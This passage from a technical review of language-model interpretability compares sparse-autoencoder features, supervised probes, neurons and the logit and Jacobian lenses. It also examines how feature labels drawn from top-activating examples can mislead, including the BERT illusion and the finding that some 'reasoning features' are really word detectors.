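| SAE feature chosen on the training texts | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 |
| First principal component | 0.652 |

The SAE feature chosen by its description performs far worse than difference of means, but choosing the feature on labelled texts closes about 90% of the gap. Most of the gap therefore comes from picking the wrong feature, which makes descriptions a poor basis for choosing a detector even when the dictionary contains a good one. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic descriptions, which tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader concepts.

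The word-count classifier reached 0.914 without seeing the model's activations, so the test texts must contain plenty of surface clues. This is a reason for caution about the other rows. The benchmark also scores whole passages, which is an easier test than whether a direction identifies the right token within a passage.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested sparse probing on 113 existing yes-or-no classification datasets, mostly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they took the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average activation on the last token differed most between the two classes, and trained a logistic regression on those features. They compared this with five standard methods applied directly to the model's activations, including logistic regression and an MLP.

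Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether an analyst who chooses probes by validation AUC does better when SAE probes are among the options. This avoids the bias in favor of SAEs that would come from picking the best SAE probe after seeing the test results. With plenty of balanced data, the analyst would pick an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes would slightly lower average test performance. Adding them also gave no average improvement when data was scarce or unbalanced. In head-to-head comparisons, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts.

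In one failure of the last kind, a feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. It was also less active on the phrase in other languages than in English.

The results depended heavily on the choice of baseline. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. The share rose to 19.6% when SAE probes could use each feature's maximum over all tokens, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use every token, through a learned weighting. An earlier report of a small SAE advantage had relied on one dataset and a weak method of pooling activations.

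Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight dictionary designs. Newer designs may be slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. They add that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, since even a perfect dictionary might offer little advantage over a good probe. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has since argued that SAEs can beat simple baselines, but its evidence concerns steering and doesn't change the detection results.

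A supervised direction is the better choice when the concept is known in advance and the analyst can collect examples. AxBench needed only 144 per concept. The main reason to search a dictionary is to find concepts nobody thought of, which a probe can't do. The two methods work well together. If a search suggests that "bank" activates a feature for financial institutions, the analyst can collect matched texts, compute a difference of means and check whether the same tokens score highly.

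### Neurons as an alternative basis

Neurons are part of the model, so unlike dictionary features, they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because many are polysemantic, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this was premature.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and m is the difference between the two logits. A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for this preference. To test one, Arora and colleagues fixed every unit of the same kind outside the circuit at its average activation and computed

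faithfulness = (m with the circuit intact − m with nothing intact) / (m in the full model − m with nothing intact)

A value of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving everything else intact, which should remove the preference.

About 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, counting the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons at each position. SAE features from Llama Scope did not give sparser circuits than neurons did. Arora and colleagues report further support from Gemma 2.

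Two choices explain the difference from earlier work. Arora and colleagues used the MLP's hidden activations, where the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately and so gives individual units a special status. Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes those units together, and circuits built from it were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used a more accurate gradient method to choose the units.

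The same distinction limits an older negative result. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) searched for the input that most activates each of 924 units in BERT, an early transformer. The best word in the vocabulary produced an average activation of 1.3, while an artificial input vector optimised for the unit produced 42.5. They concluded that single neurons do not represent words, and that it takes 250 to 450 neurons together to approximate a word. But they measured entries of the MLP's output, not its hidden units. The optimised vectors also lay far from any real word's embedding, so the activations they produced are little evidence of how the units behave on text.

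The neurons in a sparse circuit can be hard to interpret. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the method of Arora and colleagues selected 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group is described as "primarily Houston". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

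For a single token, it is sensible to list neurons as well as SAE features. In models like Llama, neuron activations can be negative, so the strongest positive and strongest negative ones need separate rankings. Baeumel and colleagues ranked a word's neurons both by raw activation and by activation as a fraction of each neuron's maximum. Both scores have the same drawbacks for neurons as for SAE features.

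### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The unembedding matrix W_U has one row for each vocabulary token, and the model multiplies it by the final residual vector, after rescaling, to get the logits. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector h from an earlier layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens skips the remaining layers and ranks the whole vocabulary. It assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. If later layers change the direction that represents a concept, the logit lens will miss that concept.

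The Jacobian lens corrects for this. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, the method measures how a small change in the vector at one position would change the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. Averaging these effects over positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix Jℓ, and the lens is

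softmax(W_U norm(Jℓ h))

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, the unembedding row for "money" is (1, 0), and the later layers swap the two coordinates. The vector h = (0, 1) at layer ℓ has a dot product of zero with the row for "money", so the logit lens does not detect the word. Jℓ applies this swap, turning h into (1, 0), and the dot product becomes 1. The row of W_U Jℓ for "money" is (0, 1), which is the direction at layer ℓ that tends to make the model output "money" now or later.

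In one of the paper's demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts to five, and the lens shows "halfway" and "done", which occur in neither the prompt nor the answer. The paper also reports that the lists are noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers, and become predictions of the next token in the last few. Another limit it describes is that the basic method can't represent a concept that takes several tokens to write, because each direction corresponds to a single vocabulary token. Neuronpedia has results for open models, and *J-Space*, a walk-through on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

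Both lenses show which words a vector would lead the model to predict, while a search for features shows which learned features the vector activates. The results can differ greatly. For example, a feature for position in a paragraph may activate strongly on "bank" without favouring any word. The lenses also rank the whole vocabulary for any vector, so there is always a top word, whereas most features in a sparse dictionary stay at zero.

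If the Jacobian lens ranks "loan" and "deposit" near the top for "bank", this is good evidence that the vector carries the financial sense in a form the model could output as words. It doesn't show which part of the vector is responsible, or which other tokens would produce the same list. Applying the lens to one feature's decoder column instead of the whole vector shows which words that feature promotes.

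## Labelling a feature from its strongest examples

A ranked list gives only feature numbers, so each entry still needs a label. Researchers usually collect the feature's top-activating examples, describe what they have in common, and test the description on new texts. A language model can write and test the descriptions, which makes labelling millions of features practical. However, the strongest examples are a tiny and unusual part of what a feature fires on, and the common tests don't always reveal what a label leaves out.

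### How automated labelling works

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline for this. They ran 10 million tokens through a model and stored the activations of every feature. For each feature, a language model called the explainer read 40 passages of 32 tokens and wrote a short label. Delimiters marked the activating tokens in each passage, and a list after it gave their activations. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200, and the labels scored about as well as ones written by a person. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that passages this short can't show that a feature depends on something a page earlier.

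A scorer model tests a label by reading it along with new passages, some of which activate the feature. The three main tests differ in what the scorer has to do. The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 passages each, using Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 labels.

| Test | The scorer's task | Cost | Correlation with human ratings |
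|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Say whether each passage activates the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens in each passage are the right ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | Predict the activation on every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

Detection and fuzzing measure accuracy, while simulation measures the correlation between predicted and true activations. Simulation takes the least compute when the scorer predicts all the tokens at once, but this requires probabilities that many commercial models don't provide. On one dictionary for Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. Random labels scored 0.51 on both, and labels for a dictionary with random weights scored slightly higher than random labels.

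Fuzzing and detection are both worth running because they catch different errors. One feature's label described verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing, since the scorer could recognise a marked "is" as such a verb. It scored only 0.43 on detection, because it didn't help the scorer decide which passages contained the right kind of "is". A gap like this suggests that a label identifies the right tokens but not the contexts in which they activate the feature.

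Detection treats a label as a classifier that predicts where the feature fires. In a 2024 blog post about the same pipeline, the research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad because it also predicts firing in many places where the feature stays at zero, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it misses every case with "won't".

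The standard measures of these errors are precision, the share of predicted firings that occur, and recall, the share of actual firings that the label predicts. A label's precision is the feature's sensitivity, and its recall is the feature's specificity.

Precision on a test set where half the passages activate the feature can be much higher than precision on ordinary text. Suppose a scorer accepts 80% of the activating passages and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. Its precision on the balanced test set is 94%. If the feature fires in only one in a thousand passages of ordinary text, the same scorer's precision there is under 2%, because the 5% applies to far more passages.

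### What twenty examples can miss

Suppose a feature fires on 10,000 tokens in a corpus, 7,000 in text about banking and 3,000 in text about rivers, and the river firings are only moderately strong. An analyst who reads the 20 strongest examples sees 0.2% of the firings, all about banking, and labels the feature "banking". The analyst would have to read down the list as far as the strongest river firings to see that the label is incomplete.

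Twenty firings drawn at random would include about six river examples, and the chance of drawing none is 0.7 to the power of 20, or about 0.08%. So the problem is mostly how the examples are chosen rather than how many there are. But rarer meanings need larger samples. If a meaning accounts for 5% of firings, 20 random firings would miss it 36% of the time, while 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time.

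A test can also fail to expose the error. If the test passages come from the top of the range too, the label "banking" looks perfect. It could do well even on a random sample of firings. If the scorer recognises every banking passage, rejects every river passage and makes no mistakes on passages where the feature doesn't fire, its accuracy on a balanced set is (70% + 100%) / 2 = 85%. This is well above the median for real labels, but the label misses 30% of the feature's firings. Recall, here 70%, shows the problem more clearly, and reading the activating passages that the scorer rejected would reveal that they are about rivers.

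*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar imbalance for real features. It identifies 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that fire mostly on a single language. Labels from the pipeline described above had an average precision of 0.85 but a recall of only 0.64, as one would expect from labels that are too narrow.

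A label can also miss the main property a feature responds to, as in two of their examples. Both features fire mainly on English, but one label describes dates, prepositions and other structural elements of formal writing, and the other describes conversational and narrative fragments. Neither mentions English, probably because an explainer that sees only English passages has no reason to treat the language as distinctive. Activating examples alone don't show which of their shared properties makes the feature fire.

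### The BERT interpretability illusion

The best-known warning about top examples predates sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) investigated whether individual neurons in BERT had meanings that people could recognise. They represented each sentence by the final-layer vector at the special token that BERT places at the start of each text. By a neuron they meant one of the 768 entries of this vector, not a hidden unit of an MLP.

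"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through the model and examined the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. Neuron 221 seemed to have an obvious meaning in one corpus, but that meaning no longer seemed to fit its top sentences from a different corpus.

| Corpus | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
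| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | Historical events, in sentences beginning with a date |
| Online novels | A character taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

The fourth corpus was a random selection from Wikipedia. The model was the same each time, but an analyst with only the Quora data could have concluded, from seemingly strong evidence, that the neuron represents questions about songs.

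To measure how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not how the researchers had selected it. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern counted only if it covered at least three of the ten sentences.

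| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Patterns rarely appeared in random sentences, so those in the top sentences were not just imagined. But they appeared as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron has a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

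Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that each corpus covers a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy, which means the corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus.

This explains why the patterns change. Patterns appear in the first place because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences at the far end of almost any direction are likely to include several neighbours, which will resemble one another whether or not the direction represents what they share. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the distances among each direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more for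 directions with a pattern than for those without one, although the overlap was small in both cases.

The remaining cause is that people are good at seeing patterns. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also recurred among the top activations. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

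The study leaves open the possibility that some directions have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five bands by activation and checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. In a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most trends found in one corpus do not hold in all the others.

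SAE features should be less vulnerable than these neurons because they are at zero on most tokens, whereas each neuron has some value on every sentence and so always has a set of top sentences. But the choice of corpus still matters. Paulo and colleagues found that about 15% of the features in a large dictionary for Gemma 2 9B did not fire in 10 million tokens from the RedPajama corpus. When they used the Pile, which is closer to the dictionary's training data, the share fell to 1%. The corpus can affect whether a feature fires, so it can also affect which of the feature's meanings appear in its top examples.

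### Specificity at different strengths

A feature's top examples aren't always a fair sample of its meaning, because its meaning can change with how strongly it activates. The Arabic-script feature described earlier, for example, was far less specific when it was barely active.

A program can't check whether a more abstract concept is present in a text. Templeton and colleagues instead asked Claude 3 Opus to grade how well a proposed label fitted the text at roughly 1,000 activations of each of four Claude 3 Sonnet features. The labels were the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, transit infrastructure, and monuments and popular tourist attractions. The text at strong activations all fitted its label very well, but the fit got worse as the activations weakened. The bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Text that weakly activated the transit feature included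 instructions for which holes to put parts through in a mechanical procedure.

Templeton and colleagues chose these four features because they had straightforward interpretations, so specificity could fall faster for a typical feature. The grading covers only text where the feature fires, so it doesn't measure sensitivity.

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) examines one feature much more closely. The feature comes from the last attention layer of a two-layer model and helps the model repeat words from earlier in the text. If a text contains "blackboard" and later "black", the feature fires on the later "black", where "board" is a likely next token. More generally, it fires on a token that came directly before "board" earlier in the text.

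The pattern is so exact that a short program could search for it. Nearly all strong activations matched it, but some weak ones were false positives. Kissane and colleagues also looked for places where the pattern occurred but the feature didn't fire. They found 68 in a million tokens, and in these cases "board" was clearly not the right continuation, often because another word was a more likely repetition.

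They then tried to disprove their label. The feature might have responded to any repeated word, but in a repeated sequence of random tokens it fired only before "board". It might have fired whenever the model predicted "board", but it stayed at zero after "the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts that token. When they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence, the feature fired. They could not have separated these explanations using the strongest examples alone, because in all of them "board" was both a repetition and the predicted next token.

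### Why weak firings fit the label less well

Interference is one possible reason. Suppose a feature's encoder row has a cosine of 0.2 with the direction of an unrelated concept, and its bias is −4. When the feature's own concept has a strength of 30, the feature fires at 26. When the unrelated concept has the same strength, the dot product is 6 and the feature fires at 2. But its own concept at a strength of 6 would also produce an activation of 2, so the activation alone doesn't show which concept is present.

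The dictionary may also be too small. The one that contains the "board" feature has about 16,000 features, for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. If a concept has no feature of its own, the dictionary approximates it by combining several others, each of which may then fire on text that doesn't fit its label.

In other cases the test is at fault. Kissane and colleagues looked at medium-strength false positives and found loose repetitions of "board" that their program was too simple to recognise. An automated grader can make the same kind of mistake. A slightly wrong label may also fit the strongest examples by luck and fail on the rest.

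The strength of an activation may also be meaningful. Templeton and colleagues suggest that a weak activation might represent low confidence that a concept is present, or a related idea rather than a central example. On that view, the bridge feature's weaker responses to other landmarks are part of what it represents, and the label should include them.

An analyst can disregard weak firings caused by interference, but should widen the label if they share a related meaning. One check is to set activations below some threshold to zero and measure the reconstruction error. Templeton and colleagues observed that zeroing them can improve specificity without substantially increasing the error, which suggests that many very weak activations are unimportant. This is much weaker evidence about activations of moderate strength.

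### Do the strongest activations matter most?

The main defence of using top examples is that large activations affect the model most, so they are the most important to interpret correctly. Templeton et al. and Kissane et al. both make this argument. It is reasonable for a single firing, because a feature contributes more to the reconstruction the more strongly it activates.

But weak and moderate firings usually outnumber strong ones, and their combined effect can be large. In the banking example, suppose the 7,000 banking firings have an average activation of 10 and the 3,000 river firings an average of 4. River firings then account for 12,000 of a total activation of 82,000, or about 15%. If the top 20 examples have an activation of 30 each, they account for 600, or 0.7%. The defence justifies giving river firings half the weight that a simple count would, but it doesn't justify ignoring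 them or relying on the top 20.

Kissane and colleagues tested the defence on the "board" feature in two ways. First, they weighted each firing by its activation and found that most of the total came from true examples of the pattern. Second, they took the text where the feature was active in a set of 10 million tokens, removed the feature from the reconstructed attention output, and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. Places where the next token was "board" accounted for 82% of the increase.

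This is good evidence that the label captures most of what this feature does. It is also an easy case, because the feature sits in the last layer of a tiny model and its main effect is to make one token more likely. The experiment groups the results by the correct next token, not by activation strength, so it doesn't directly compare strong firings with weak ones. A more direct test would remove the feature separately in each tenth of its activation range and add up the effects.

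The defence is also less relevant to someone who started from a particular token. If a feature has an activation of 5 on "bank" and its top examples are all above 30, a label based on those examples may describe the feature well but still be wrong about "bank". The most useful examples for that person are ones where the feature fires about as strongly as it does on their token.

### Sampling across the range

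The obvious remedy is to draw examples from the whole range of activations. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the top examples, from a random sample of activating examples, and from equal numbers of examples from each decile of the activation distribution. They tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature, ten from each decile, and 100 that didn't.

Labels from the top examples were less accurate on average than labels from random or decile samples, in both fuzzing and detection. They made it easier to rule out passages where the feature doesn't fire, but harder to identify passages where it does, especially in the weaker deciles. Random and decile sampling gave almost identical results, as expected, because a random sample contains about the same number of firings from each decile. EleutherAI had found the same disadvantage for top examples in GPT-2.

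Sampling across the range doesn't always produce a better label, as two features show.

| Feature | Examples used | Label, shortened | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Top only | Something that separates or protects one thing from another | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, or "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Top only | Food, eating and leftovers | 0.89 | 0.89 |
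| Food | Whole range | Words near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The buffer feature also responds to words that merely look like "buffer", which its top examples didn't show. The food feature's top examples had a clear pattern, but the weaker examples obscured it, and the explainer produced a vague grammatical description that scores little better than guessing.

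It therefore makes sense to use the top examples to propose a label and a random sample of firings to test it. The analyst can estimate specificity by marking each of 100 random firings as fitting the label or not, then read the ones that don't fit to see whether they have something in common. Templeton and colleagues display examples from equally wide bands of activation between zero and the maximum. These are convenient for reading, but if most firings are weak, strong firings will be over-represented. To estimate overall specificity from such bands, the analyst has to weight each band's result by the number of firings it contains.

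### Other corpora and harder negatives

Sampling across the activation range cannot reveal a meaning that is absent from the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets. These should contain different kinds of text, since two collections of encyclopedia articles are likely to have the same gaps. At least one should resemble the text in which the analyst found the feature. Templeton and colleagues note that their example corpora contain none of the dialogue data used to fine-tune Claude, so the examples may not clearly show features that specialise in it.

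Testing a label also requires difficult examples on which the feature does not fire. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of tokens, so a random passage without the feature is usually unrelated to the label and easy for the scorer to reject. Paulo and colleagues point out that such passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a certain context, because the word rarely appears in them.

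EleutherAI proposes taking negative examples from neighbouring features, those whose decoder columns have a high cosine similarity with that of the feature under test. A label such as "finance" might then have to distinguish a feature for banks from one for insurance. Neighbours can fire on the same passage, so the analyst must first check that the feature under test is at zero there. EleutherAI acknowledges that its first version did not handle this thoroughly. The analyst can also write counterexamples aimed at a particular label.

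### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score for a label is ambiguous, because the feature may be incoherent or the explainer may have described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by not using labels. They count a feature as interpretable if a person who has seen some texts that activate it can identify others that do.

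The main test is intruder detection. The judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the feature, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. All four activating passages come from the same decile of activation strength, so performance can be compared across strengths. Delimiters mark the activating tokens in those passages and a similar number of random tokens in the intruder, so that the marks don't give it away.

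Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They averaged 64% accuracy overall and 78% in the highest activation deciles. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. Their accuracy was lower for weak activations but still clearly better than guessing, and on the most interpretable features it stayed above 75% even in the lowest deciles, so weak activations are not just noise, at least in these dictionaries.

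Language models can replace human judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the human scores, although it tended to rate features as less interpretable than the humans did. Llama 3.1 8B was a poor judge, with an accuracy of 27%.

A variant of the test is relevant to whether top examples are representative. All five passages activate the feature, but one comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a feature only marked whether one concept was present, strength would carry no information and accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one out 51% of the time when four passages came from the highest decile and one from the lowest. When four came from the lowest and one from the highest, its accuracy was about 13%, worse than guessing.

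This is probably because strong examples closely resemble each other, so a weak one stands out among them, while weak examples vary too much for a strong one to stand out. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot both represent a single concept and treat it as simply present or absent. The top examples therefore make a feature look more uniform than it is.

Intruder detection requires a capable language model, so Paulo and Belrose also developed a cheaper test. Example embedding scoring uses a small model that turns each passage into a vector, and checks whether activating passages lie close together. For a new activating passage q, the score is

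Δ = average cosine of q with activating passages − average cosine of q with non-activating passages

A similar calculation for non-activating passages swaps the two groups, and the results combine into an AUC for the feature. These scores correlated at 0.78 with human performance on the intruder task, compared with 0.77 for fuzzing and 0.48 for detection.

The embedding model reached that figure only after fine-tuning; without it, the correlation was 0.42. Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned on about 300 features that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection, so the model may be best at recognising the kinds of feature that ordinary labels already describe well.

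Neither test produces a label, and both use random passages as negatives, so a feature for banks and one for finance in general could both score very well without the scores distinguishing them. The tests are most useful before labelling, to show whether a feature is coherent at the strength it has on the chosen token. If judges can't find the intruder at that strength, a label based on the top examples shouldn't be trusted for that token.

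### Labels without examples

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead label features without any examples. They object that labels from top examples describe what the texts have in common rather than what the feature represents. They fine-tune a language model to describe a feature when the feature's decoder column is added to the model's activations. Once trained, the model can label new features without searching a corpus.

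But the training labels come from Neuronpedia, and the explainers that wrote them worked from top-activating examples. The evaluation also measures agreement with Neuronpedia's labels, so a label that correctly included a second meaning found only at moderate activation strength could count as wrong. Meng and colleagues kept only features whose top examples showed a coherent pattern that supported the label, and they acknowledge that agreement does not establish that a label is correct.

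Even by this measure, the results vary widely. On Gemma 3 27B, the labels agreed for 52% of 1,000 test features at layer 16 with the largest training set, and for 27% at layer 53 with half as much training data. The method could make labelling much cheaper, but we would need to test its labels on activations from the whole range to know whether it avoids the narrowness of top examples.

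## Telling a word detector from a concept detector

A label can be wrong even when it fits almost every example. If a concept usually comes with certain words, a feature that responds only to the words will fire on much the same texts as one that responds to the concept. Both will probably get the concept's name, because the texts seem to be about the concept.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests whether features called "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to the stock phrases that come with it. Language models use many such phrases when they work through a problem in writing, including "wait", "therefore" and "first, I need to". Earlier work had compared feature activations on this kind of text with activations on other text, and gave the label to the features that differed most.

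### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

The main experiments cover 14 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The models are two sizes of Gemma 3 and a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The reasoning texts are worked solutions to maths problems or step-by-step answers to general questions, and the comparison texts come from the Pile. In each configuration, the researchers ranked all features by Cohen's d between the two kinds of text and kept the top 100 as candidates. These candidates tended to be more active on the reasoning texts, with an average d ranging from 0.68 to 1.04 across configurations.

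In the Gemma 3 models, the top 100 features for maths and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32. That is far more than chance would produce, but it counts against the "reasoning" label, because a feature for reasoning in general should appear on both lists.

To find the tokens that trigger each candidate feature, the researchers then averaged the feature's activation over every occurrence of a token in the reasoning texts and ranked the tokens by this average. They did the same for sequences of two and three tokens. They inserted three of the ten strongest tokens into ordinary passages of 64 tokens, using eight methods that included putting the tokens at the start, scattering them through the passage, and inserting the longer sequences instead. For each method, they compared the feature's peak activation in 500 passages with insertions and 500 without, and they classified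 the feature by the largest d of the eight. The last column below combines the counts from all 14 configurations.

| Class | Cutoff | Share of 1,400 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | d of at least 0.8, p below 0.01 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | d from 0.5 to 0.8, p below 0.01 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | d from 0.2 to 0.5, p below 0.05 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | d below 0.2, or p of 0.05 or more | 26% |

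The paper reports that 45% to 90% of candidates activated after insertion, across 22 configurations. That range covers the first three classes and holds for the 14 main configurations. The other eight, which use other models or ranking scores, widen it to 43–96%.

"Activated" is also a generous term, because the classes are based on the shift in average peak activation, not on whether a silent feature started to fire. If peak activations follow a normal distribution, a d of 0.2 means that a random passage with insertions has a higher peak than a random one without them 56% of the time. A d of 0.8 raises this to 71%. With 500 passages per group, chance is unlikely to explain even a d of 0.2, but with an effect that small, the feature could easily respond to something else as well.

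It is better to compare the effect of inserting a few tokens with the difference between reasoning and ordinary text, which is what made the features candidates. In eight of the 14 main configurations, the average effect of insertion was larger than that difference. In the two Gemma 2 models among the additional runs, it was less than half as large. How much the words explain therefore depends heavily on the model and its dictionary.

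The mean can also overstate the match. On maths, in layer 22 of the larger Gemma 3 model, insertion raised the candidates' mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on real reasoning.

The researchers compared passages containing inserted trigger tokens with untouched passages, so some of the effect could come from the disruption of inserting words. In the one configuration with a breakdown by method, putting the tokens at the start worked best for 70% of features, and a feature that responds to disjointed openings might react to any three words there. The experiment lacks a control for this, such as inserting three equally common words that don't trigger the feature.

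Measuring how much of a feature's activation comes from a few tokens would take less compute, but it can mislead, because a feature can fire on many different tokens even when three of them are enough to activate it. The researchers computed the share due to each candidate's 30 strongest tokens. The average share was lowest, at 40%, in layer 17 of the smaller Gemma 3 model on maths, yet insertion shifted 90% of the candidates there.

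### Counterexamples for the remaining features

The context-dependent features might respond to a longer pattern of words, or to reasoning itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests up to 20 of them per configuration, 248 in all, with the help of Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini read each feature's trigger tokens and strongest passages, guessed what pattern the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of text to prove the reasoning label wrong:

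- Texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning. These counted as false positives if the feature's peak exceeded half its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- Paraphrases of the strongest reasoning passages, with the same content in different words. These counted as false negatives if the peak stayed below 5% of that maximum.

For each feature, Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and could stop once it had three successes of each kind. It then classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature, with high confidence for 236 of them. The additional runs tested another 126 features with the same result.

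Some features are clearly word detectors. One fires on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", with an activation of about 677 whether the writer is planning a calculation or wiping a table. Activation of a feature like this is almost no evidence of whether the model is working through a hard problem.

Feature 1430, in layer 22 of the smaller Gemma 3 model, is less clear-cut. One of the passages that activate it most strongly is about subtracting 5 from both sides of an equation, which looks like reasoning. Gemini concluded that the feature detects technical and geometric words such as "cube", "rectangle" and "samples", along with adverbs such as "accurately". The feature activated strongly on Gemini's description of a sculpture in which a large cube rests on a wide rectangle, even though the text contains no reasoning. It barely activated on a paraphrase that works out how to cut a pie into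 12 equal wedges.

These counterexamples are good evidence against the label "reasoning", but they don't establish the explanation Gemini proposed instead. The sculpture text contains many of the suspected words at once, so it doesn't show which of them matter. None of the three strongly activating passages the paper prints for this feature contains any of the words Gemini named. Two of them contain "both" and the other contains "each", which suggests a different explanation that nobody tested. Removing the suspected words from the sculpture text one at a time would show which ones the feature depends on.

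The search for counterexamples is also demanding, because a feature can fail on just three bad results out of as many as 50 attempts of each kind. The model that writes the attempts also gives the verdict. The researchers did not run the procedure on a feature already known to track its concept, so we don't know whether any feature could pass.

Some of the test texts are debatable too. One that supposedly contains no reasoning begins "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated", which is at least practical planning. Conversely, one paraphrase turned a passage that works out where AI raises ethical problems into a flat statement of where they are most prominent. If the feature doesn't activate on that paraphrase, it may be because the reasoning is gone.

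### Why sparsity may favour a fixed cue

The study offers a theoretical reason to expect features for words that accompany reasoning. Suppose every reasoning text contributes a cue and some content to the activation vector. The cue, such as the word "wait", always points in the same direction. The content of the reasoning varies from text to text, so it spreads over many directions, with only a small component along each. The sparsity penalty effectively subtracts a fixed amount from every component and sets the smallest ones to zero, which shrinks the cue slightly but can remove nearly all of the content.

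For example, suppose the cue and the content each have a length of about 1, and the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each component. The cue keeps 0.8. If the content spreads evenly over 100 directions, its typical component is only 0.1, and about 1% of its squared length remains. If it spreads over four directions, the typical component is 0.5, and about half remains. TopK dictionaries have a similar problem, because a few active features can't cover many small components.

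The loss comes from the limit on how many features can be active. Training a better dictionary with the same limit would not remove it, even if the dictionary contained exactly the right directions.

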